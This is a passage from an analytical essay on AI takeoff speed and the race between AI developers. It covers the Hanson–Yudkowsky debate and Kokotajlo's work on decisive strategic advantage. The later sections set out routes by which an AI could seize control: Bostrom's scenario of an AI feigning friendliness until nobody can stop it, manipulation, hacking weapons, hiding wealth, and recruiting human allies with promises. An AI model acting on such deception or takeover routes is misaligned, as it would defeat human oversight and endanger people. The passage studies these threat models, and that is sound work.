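The 27 hours and OpenAI's 15 minutes are not directly comparable, because the first is for a 50 percent success rate and the second is for 80 percent. But the gap remains when both are measured at 80 percent. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 percent of the time. Using a rule of thumb that converts capability scores into time horizons, Naam put the 80 percent horizon at about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These are about 16 and 44 times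 as long as OpenAI's 15 minutes.

A benchmark needs answers that a computer can check. AI is unusually good at tasks with such answers because developers can cheaply train it on huge numbers of them. This is also why AI has moved so fast in mathematics, where it has settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam expects more of this "narrow superintelligence" wherever machines can verify the results, but doubts that it will carry over to judgment in general.

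A solution can also pass an automatic check without being good enough to use. According to March 2026 research in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes written by AI agents that passed automatic tests.

Workplace data can also understate what AI can do. People tend to give a better assistant harder work, so the success rate on "15-minute tasks" could stay flat while the tasks in that category got harder. An employee may also step in because it is quicker than waiting, even if the AI would eventually have succeeded. OpenAI's flat trend is therefore weak evidence that its models had stopped improving at research, though it is better evidence that people were still correcting them constantly.

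### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he calculates, from what he considers the best current data, that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He argues more generally that improving AI has diminishing returns at every step, which he thinks would remain even if AI did all the research.

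In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a multiplication factor of 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement of 10 points would lead to further improvements totaling about 1 to 2.5 points. AI would keep getting better, but mostly because companies bought more chips and hired more people.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 1.9-fold rise in research effort, while the loop needs a threefold rise. On a logarithmic scale, this makes the loop about 1.7 times too weak, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's. But their estimate depends on staff reports that they consider exaggerated, so the true shortfall may be closer to Naam's figure. Because these two careful estimates differ by a factor of three or more, neither is a good basis for a confident forecast.

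METR's assessment came out after Naam's essay and makes the loop look somewhat stronger. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic removed the details from the public version, so Naam and other critics cannot put them into their own models.

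An automated company might try to make up for a weak loop by running millions of AI researchers at once. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that additional agents help solve many problems quickly but do much less to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as agents are added, far faster than in the models that predict an intelligence explosion. He concedes that he has less experimental data than he would like. His evidence also comes from current AI systems, and better ones might be better at dividing up the work.

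Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, introduced the essay by saying that he was agnostic about a takeoff and unsure how much the question mattered in practice. He thought the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. But the speed matters for the argument about rights and survival, because people could do much more to prepare in 14 years than in 14 months.

### Comparison with AI 2027

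*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of a fast takeoff. In it, AI makes a fictional leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026 and about three times as fast in January 2027. An AI that can do all the company's programming arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. This would be a hard takeoff because the step from automated programming to superintelligence takes months.

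Mowshowitz reads METR's doubling as several months ahead of the scenario. The two aren't directly comparable, because the scenario counts only better algorithms, while Anthropic's test scores also reflect larger training runs. If algorithms and compute each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. That is the scenario's figure for January 2027, which supports Mowshowitz's reading. But if the overall pace has increased only 1.4 times, algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast, which is roughly on schedule. Both algorithm figures would be lower if AI caused only part of the acceleration.

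The evidence from task lengths is also mixed. The scenario implies that by July 2026 the best AI would complete 11-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Naam's converted figure for GPT-6 Astra matches this, but OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes is far below it. Naam therefore disputes the scenario writers' claim that events are following it closely.

The scenario has so far been largely accurate about how much AI helps human researchers. Its later stages depend on AI doing research without them, but measurements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Epoch all show that AI still relies on people when doing research.

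### What a doubled pace implies

A doubled pace is well short of a hard takeoff. If the rise from human level to superintelligence would have taken ten years at the old rate, it would now take five. For it to take six months, progress would have to be 20 times the old rate.

If METR is right about the cause, the doubling shows that AI can noticeably speed up AI research long before it can do the research alone. A takeoff could therefore be well under way before anyone announces a fully automated laboratory. But the doubling doesn't show how much more AI must improve before the pace doubles again.

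Suppose, for illustration, that the next doubling requires as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years. At twice the old pace, that would take one year. The table shows when the pace would reach various multiples of the old rate, depending on how much progress each later doubling requires.

| Progress needed for each later doubling | 4 times the old pace | 8 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
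| the same every time | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.75 years |
| twice as much every time | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| four times as much every time | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |

In the top row, the pace becomes infinite after two years, unless the time needed to train each new model limits it first. The bottom row looks like a soft takeoff. METR's estimate is compatible with all three rows, although METR did not find strong diminishing returns, which counts slightly against the bottom one. Another year of measurements would not show which row is right, because all three are identical until the pace reaches four times the old rate. After eighteen months, the pace would be eight times the old rate in the top row and four times in the other two. Anyone who waited for clear evidence of the top row would then have at most six months to respond.

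## Whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest

A company that doubles its research pace pulls ahead only if its rivals don't speed up too. Much of what could make a takeoff fast would help every developer, since any developer's AI can run on fast chips, work in thousands of copies and edit its own code. Hanson pointed out that these are advantages over human brains, not over other AI projects, so several projects could go through a takeoff together even if it took only weeks. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the subject, suggests that this is why Christiano doubts there would be a single winner. The runners-up would have almost equally capable AI, so they could fight back.

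One project can get far ahead only if something stops its gains from spreading to the others. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether anything would.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The posts and a transcript are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both men expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky thought the growth would probably start with "a brain in a box in a basement", a small project whose AI outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson thought there was a small chance of this and was glad that somebody was working on it.

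Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It keeps improving them in secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries at once. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood what computers would be good for earlier than almost anyone, but it never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually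 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because, like Intel's, it improved the tools but not the minds of the people using them.

Hanson also compared AI with the three events he thought had sped up growth the most: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their nearest relatives, who could neither copy nor trade with them. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through other people copying them. Edinburgh, an early center of the Industrial Revolution, gained only a modest advantage because it needed the rest of the economy and others could imitate it. The first movers' advantage shrank each time, and Hanson expected this to continue because information now leaks more easily. He called the evidence useful but weak, which is fair because the trend rests on only three cases.

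Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the arrival of humans. In 2008 AI projects resembled species, which share genes among their own members but not with other species. Each project had its own design, and hardly any used knowledge that another program had learned. He argued that even two AIs with the same code would struggle to share what they knew, because each would form its own concepts from its first experiences. Improvements to their code would be equally hard to pass on. An AI that could adapt another AI's improvements to its own design would already know enough to improve itself, so the takeoff would start before AIs could trade improvements.

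That last step leaves out the engineers, who can read about an improvement to one AI and build it into another long before either AI understands it.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on a common one, which makes copying easier. He also thought that a mind's abilities come mostly from what it knows. He compared this to a city, whose strength comes mostly from what is already there, and doubted that a new city in the desert could beat New York just by having a better layout. If he was right, a project with a brilliant design but little knowledge would still have to learn from everyone else. Yudkowsky thought design mattered far more. In 2011 he guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build a human-like mind, so one team could plausibly find the last few.

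They also disagreed about small leads. Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis by Carl Shulman, another contributor to the debate, which suggested that whoever could run emulated brains 10 percent faster would soon control the whole market for them. Hanson replied that being 10 percent better at one thing is not usually a big advantage, because products compete on many things at once. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets. He had just cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business.

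The Jane Street audience started 45 to 40 in favor of Yudkowsky's position and ended 33 to 32 against it, with many more people undecided.

Hanson has since repeated his case several times. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced a passage in which Hanson compares the local scenario to a comic-book plot and lists fifteen arguments against it. Two of these are that most economic progress does not come from basic research and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the sources behind such claims were much less conclusive than the claims, and Muehlhauser agreed.

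In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the chance of a version of the scenario in which the AI's goals also change radically as it grows at much less than 1 percent. He reasoned that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, rarely improve a broad range of abilities, and rarely stay secret within one project for long, so a technology that did all three would be rarer still. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But they may not be independent, because a project has the most reason to hide an advance that is both large and broadly useful.

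### How their predictions have fared

The debate contains many side predictions that people can now check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate began, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. The table summarises its main verdicts.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | yes | no | Yudkowsky |
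| Which will come first, AI or emulated brains? | emulated brains, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | yes, once designs converge | no | Hanson (disputed) |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | yes | not much | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | computing power and knowledge | algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need what humans have already learned? | yes | much less | unclear |

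Most leading AI systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help nearly everyone. This is close to what Hanson predicted.

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Since 2012, however, progress in AI has depended on huge increases in computing power. That makes it much less plausible that a project in someone's basement could take the lead. But it also means that only a few companies can afford to compete, and having so few rivals makes it easier for one of them to get ahead.

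Some commenters on the review thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing. They argued that one language model cannot absorb another's knowledge directly and can only train on text the other produces, and that developers mostly train each new model from scratch. But how a rival acquires an ability hardly matters to who gets ahead, and training on the leader's text may be good enough.

The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence for his side. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without human knowledge. Language models are much more general, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written.

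In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several, which now looks far too long. His successful predictions are mostly about whether gains spread, which is the question here. But they come from a period when people made the improvements and often published them, so they are weaker evidence about a company whose AI makes most of its discoveries in private.

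### Two projects six months apart

The value of a head start depends on the growth curve. Imagine two projects that follow the same curve, with the second six months behind. If ability grows exponentially with k = 0.5 a year, the leader always has e^0.25, or 1.28, times the follower's ability. If growth follows the accelerating equation dA/dt = 0.5A^1.5, the leader's advantage at time t is

((4.5 − t) / (4 − t))²

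This grows without limit as t approaches 4. The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader is.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth, six months apart | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Accelerating growth, six months apart | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| Accelerating growth, two months apart | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 7.1 |

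The follower in the middle row never falls more than six months behind. At year 3.9 the leader's ability is 1,600 and the follower's is 44, a level the leader reached at year 3.4.

After one year, the advantage is 1.28 on one curve and 1.36 on the other, so a close race early on is poor evidence that the race will stay close. If the follower could copy enough from leaks to stay only two months behind, the final gap would be about sevenfold instead of 36-fold (last row).

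A ceiling on ability would make the large gap temporary. If the leader stopped improving at 1,600, the follower would catch up six months later. The leader would have been at least four times as capable as the follower for about ten months, and how much that matters depends on what it could do in that time.

### What would shrink a lead or widen it

An AI project normally gets most of its ideas, tools and chips from other people. Before the crossover, when the AI does not yet supply most of the effort behind its own improvement, most of that improvement therefore comes from the rest of the world. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that this suggests the rest of the world is improving about as quickly.

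In the same reading group, Christiano discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He noted that even this would leave it with only a modest share of world output. A lead could also come from a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research abruptly became the most important activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and that a slow change of the same kind wouldn't matter much.

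In 2008 Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and Yudkowsky agreed with them and added several more. Kokotajlo later made a shorter list for AI projects. Several things would shrink a lead:

- Employees who change jobs or talk too freely take ideas with them, including knowledge of what did not work.
- A thief who copies a model's files gets the whole model at once, though not the chips to run it on.
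- Published results help every project that reads them.
- Customers can use the leader's AI for their own research, and rivals can train their models on its answers.
- Companies that buy from the same chipmakers all benefit when the chips improve.
- Governments can limit how much power one company gets, and companies can agree to share their gains.

Other things would widen it:

- A company that keeps its discoveries secret can use everyone else's published work as well as its own.
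- It can use its best model internally for months and sell a weaker one, or none.
- It can spend early profits on chips, leaving fewer for its rivals.
- A reputation for being ahead attracts researchers and investors.
- It can lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to compete.
- An AI could take over poorly defended computers and then keep other AIs off them. Many projects can use the same idea at once, but they can't all use the same chip.

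If the leading project sells its best model, it earns money for chips but also helps its rivals. Keeping the model secret protects the project's ideas but gives up that income. Selling a slightly weaker model brings in some income while protecting some of the ideas, and it also makes the project's lead look smaller than it is.

### How close the race was in 2026

Public rankings show a close race. The site Arena ranks language models by users' votes on which model gave the better answer. According to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), OpenAI dominated for more than a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024. The rankings have changed dozens of times over the past three years, and the difference between first and tenth place is often not statistically significant.

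The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, also shows frequent changes. The table gives the top three companies' best scores.

| 2026 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic, 49 | Google, 48 |
| 7 June | Anthropic, 61.4 | OpenAI, 60.2 | Google, 57.2 |
| 17 July | Anthropic, 60 | OpenAI, 59 | Moonshot AI, 57 |

The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, and those for 7 June come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis revised the index in June, so scores are comparable only within a row.

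*Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google also held first place for a time between the dates in the first two rows, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google took the lead again in October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was open only to selected users, and Anthropic had regained it by mid-November. First place therefore passed from one company to another at least four times in 2026.

The number of serious competitors also grew. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50 on the revised index. By 17 July, six companies did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the lead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had shrunk from four points to one. OpenAI led a separate index of coding agents, with 80 points to Anthropic's 77. A lead in coding might matter more for self-improvement than a lead in general ability.

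The leading Chinese developers are close too. According to Fudan University's summary of a 2026 report on AI, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 2.7 percent, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly abilities reach people outside the leading companies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The gap averaged 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports a similar lag in June, when the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

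The lag is longer on some skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found the most capable open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October and about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly.

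Public tests may make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public data, but eight to ten months behind on those with private data. Developers may tune their models to public tests or accidentally include the questions in training data.

Rankings also leave out most of the companies' unreleased models. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 four points ahead of the next model, but nobody could use it at the time, and the best available model was the older Claude Opus 4.8. METR saw some of Anthropic's unreleased models, but nobody has published a comparison of every company's best internal model, so the gap between the leaders is unknown.

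The public evidence still makes it unlikely that any one company was far ahead in 2026. If one had been, its rivals would probably not have kept overtaking its released models within months. But this evidence is a much weaker guide to what would happen if growth accelerated. On the accelerating curve above, a leader four months ahead would have a 1.2-fold advantage at year 1 and a 19-fold advantage at year 3.9.

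### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even in a soft takeoff. He put the chance of this at 30 percent or more, assuming Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast.

He argued that technology since the Industrial Revolution has moved so fast that a 30-year lead could decide a war. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have then.

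Many people had objected that no project could get such a lead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones. If there are 1,000 published ideas, a leader with 100 secret ones can use 1,100, and a runner-up with 50 can use 1,050. The leader is ahead even though it discovered less than a tenth of the total. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, its lead grows.

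He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research would, because they depend on people and institutions that would change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its atomic bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology secret, but he thought an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project. A project also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors or a parent company could support it for years. DeepMind, for example, was then losing something like a billion dollars a year.

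In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and the lead later shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals who discover 100 a year. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

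He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project relies only on its own ideas, and in the example of two projects six months apart. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

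Kokotajlo concluded that a leading project that produces only a small part of overall progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He came to think that any takeoff where many projects contribute would automatically and strongly work against one project dominating.

He still thought that faster progress reduces the lead a project needs, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. When a commenter argued that leaks and spying would not keep up with technology, he agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh his correction.

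The lag of open-weight models is a rough test of whether followers share in the leaders' gains. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast since October 2025. If the followers had sped up equally, their lag in months should have shrunk, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it grew slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that the leaders kept a meaningful share of their gains to themselves, although the period is short and METR's estimate covers only one company.

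Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company that could gain control of the US government would not need to fight it.

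## How a lead could become control that nobody can resist

Even if a company's AI is 36 times as capable as its nearest rival's, the company still has to obey the police, pay its suppliers and keep the electricity on. Premise 3 of the argument is that a large enough lead could free its holder from these limits.

### Having the advantage and using it

A leader has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is big enough for it to take over the world, whether or not it ever does.

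In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

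Someone with a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it to create a singleton. A singleton can also form without anyone gaining such an advantage. For example, states might agree to merge into a democratic world republic. A moral code might also spread because its followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders, which gives outsiders a reason to adopt it. If the code were strict enough to coordinate the whole world, Bostrom would count it as a singleton, as he would a world dictatorship or an AI that nobody could overrule.

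If the singleton were a world republic, citizens could take officials to court or vote them out, so they would keep enforceable rights against the people in charge. They would have no such rights against a dictator or an AI that faced no internal checks, which is the kind of singleton the old argument is about.

Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, such as an end to arms races. His main worry was that nothing would correct a bad one. Today a badly run country may fall behind its competitors or lose people to emigration, and its citizens can see that others live better. None of this could happen under a bad singleton that covered the whole world, and with good enough surveillance such a regime might last forever.

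Bostrom thought some kind of singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. The recent trend is less clear, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

### What the leader would need from others

*Superintelligence 8*, part of the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI makes a long-term plan and pretends to be friendly while it prepares, then acts openly once nobody can stop it. But the AI starts inside a computer, so at some point it needs people or machines to act for it.

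New technology probably needs the most physical help. An AI might design a better weapon in an afternoon, but people would still have to get the materials, build the factory and test the result. Kokotajlo argues that better software for drones, missile defences, cyberattacks and military intelligence might be enough, without any new hardware. The AI wouldn't have to wait for a factory, but it would have to get its software into weapons that belong to somebody else's army.

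Money could pay for factories and weapons. If an investment fund started with $1 billion and doubled every month, it would have about $1 trillion after ten months. But money is only useful while other people honor it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worried about a trading AI that collected much of the world's wealth, and another replied that governments would close the stock markets for good before letting that happen. In Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano similarly thought a company that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources itself. An AI could hide its wealth in many seemingly unconnected companies, but it would still need banks and courts to treat those companies as legitimate.

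Persuasion avoids some of these problems because it lets an AI use power that people already have. An AI that advises a general doesn't need soldiers of its own. Kokotajlo imagines a war between human factions in which one side relies on an AI for strategy, and the AI somehow ends up in charge. This route requires very little hardware, but it requires a lot of cooperation from people. The general can stop listening at any time, unless he depends on the AI so heavily that he would lose without it.

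To act without other people's consent, the AI would need force, which is expensive. If the billion-dollar team in Christiano's example became 1,000 times as productive, it could do the work of a trillion-dollar team, but the world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2024. Another commenter replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, because controlling a small but important part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough.

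Hacking might let an AI capture some of those weapons with few resources. But captured drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and as long as people supply these, they can refuse to continue. To gain control that nobody could resist, an AI would need robots that could run mines, power stations and factories, or people who would keep working for it whatever it did.

It takes less power to destroy people than to rule them. An engineered disease could kill most of humanity and leave its maker without a working economy. An AI that needed the economy would have a reason to wait until it could replace human workers, but one that didn't care about its own future might not. The danger to human survival could therefore arrive before anyone had a decisive strategic advantage.

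To stay in control, the leader also has to stop others from catching up. One commenter in the reading group thought this would mean searching practically everywhere for small hidden AIs. Another thought the leader could tolerate other AIs and just limit their computing power. This sounds more feasible, since large data centers and chip factories are hard to hide, but it would still require inspectors or machines that could do their job.

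A government that believes another country's AI project is about to produce a decisive advantage has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the project first. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem worthwhile also imply that the race would increase the risk of war between great powers. So if governments believe AI can give a country a decisive advantage, it becomes harder for any country to gain one openly. But in a hard takeoff, rivals would have much less time to notice and attack.

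### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States may once have had a decisive strategic advantage. It was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). Experts and government officials often compare this period with the arrival of superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

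Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, describes two ways the United States might have turned its nuclear monopoly into world control. One was to build more bombs, threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike, and launch one if necessary. Von Neumann supported this idea, and when people talked of bombing the Soviet Union at five o'clock, he asked "why not one o'clock?" The philosopher Bertrand Russell also supported it at times, though he later campaigned against nuclear weapons.

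The other way was to use the monopoly to bargain for a world government that would control all nuclear weapons. The United States proposed a milder version, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. Under it, an international agency would have taken charge of nuclear technology, and no country could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could have outvoted it.

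It is unclear whether the American advantage was decisive. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought it probably was, and that the United States could have prevented the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. A commenter in Grace's reading group was more doubtful, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to losing a few more cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

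The small size of the arsenal supports this doubt. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, according to figures its government later declassified. If the advantage was ever decisive, it was probably only near the end of the monopoly.

The answer also depends on what the United States was willing to do. Another comment on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable, and adds that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on one's values. A more ruthless government with the same bombs might have had such an advantage.

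#### Why an AI might act differently

Bostrom thought that an AI in a similar position might be less restrained. States are usually unwilling to risk everything for a good chance of getting much more. Suppose a state with 30 percent of the world's resources can take a gamble with equal chances of getting everything or losing everything. The gamble leaves it with 50 percent on average, so it should accept if twice as many resources are always twice as good.

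But suppose the value of resources grows with their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. Then 30 percent is worth 0.55 and the gamble is worth 0.50, so the state should refuse. People and governments tend to be at least this cautious. An AI might be less cautious if it wanted something it could always use more resources to produce.

Human groups that seize power also have to worry about betrayal by their own members, a problem that an AI with a single set of goals would not have. If 60 people out of 100 seize power from the other 40, nothing stops 35 of the 60 from pushing out the remaining 25 afterwards. Conspiracies are hard to hold together because everyone who joins has to worry about being in the next group to lose.

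However, an AI company may run millions of copies of its AI, and differences in their instructions or later training could give them conflicting goals. Grace noted that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity without acting as one party, because different people might control them. Anyone who treats the AI as a single party would therefore have to show that its copies would act together.

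An AI might also have a less destructive way to win. A first strike in the late 1940s would have meant destroying about twenty Soviet cities. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical country that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Many leaders who would never order the destruction of cities might flip that switch, and so might an AI with fairly strong scruples about killing.

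An AI might not always use its advantage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several things that might hold it back, including goals that limited resources would satisfy, a way of making decisions that doesn't always seek the best outcome, and uncertainty about whether a takeover would work. The United States showed restraint during its nuclear monopoly, but this is a single case, and that government had to answer to voters and had just finished a world war. We can infer little from it about what Stalin would have done with the same monopoly, and even less about what an AI would do.

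### Small armies that conquered empires

In the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, the winners appeared to have far less power than the losers. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he had captured the Aztec capital. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's small force ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom for him, executed him anyway and took the city of Cuzco in 1533, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

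Kokotajlo discusses both men in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Kokotajlo is responding to the claim that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. He concludes that a small force with better technology and more cunning than its opponents can sometimes conquer a large region, even if neither advantage is overwhelming.

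#### Allies and disease

The Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local allies. Cortés retook the Aztec capital in 1521 with new Indigenous allies after a three-month siege, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Those allies numbered in the tens of thousands. Pizarro likewise found local allies by exploiting conflicts within the Inca Empire. One commenter in Grace's reading group pointed out that local rebels joined the Spaniards because they wrongly expected to remain in a good position afterwards.

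This makes the conquests less astonishing as military victories, but they are still relevant to AI. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also recruit people who hoped to gain from its success. A small force doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else if it can get others to fight each other, and it can do that with promises alone if people believe them.

Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital and badly weakened its army before the city fell, as Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* explains. Kokotajlo answered that disease could hardly have reduced the empires' strength by more than 90 percent, so a small force that beat an opponent originally 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its leaders and its ability to organise, so its strength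 could fall by much more than its population.

For a while Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but he dropped this qualification after reading three long histories of the conquests. Afonso's success supports him because disease played no part in it. But Afonso got more help from home than the Spaniards did, and he mostly captured ports instead of taking over whole states. None of the three conquests is a clean example of a small force taking over a large, healthy and united country.

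The size of the technology gap is also disputed. Kokotajlo considered it modest, since the Aztecs could kill armored soldiers and the Spaniards had little gunpowder. A commenter quoted a military historian who thought Native American military technology was thousands of years behind. If the historian is right, the American examples don't show that a small technological lead is enough.

Kokotajlo saw little sign that he had picked only the successes, because the Spaniards had conquered the two largest empires in the Americas within a few years of each other. But some smaller expeditions ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four members of the expedition survived.

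#### Experience and preparation

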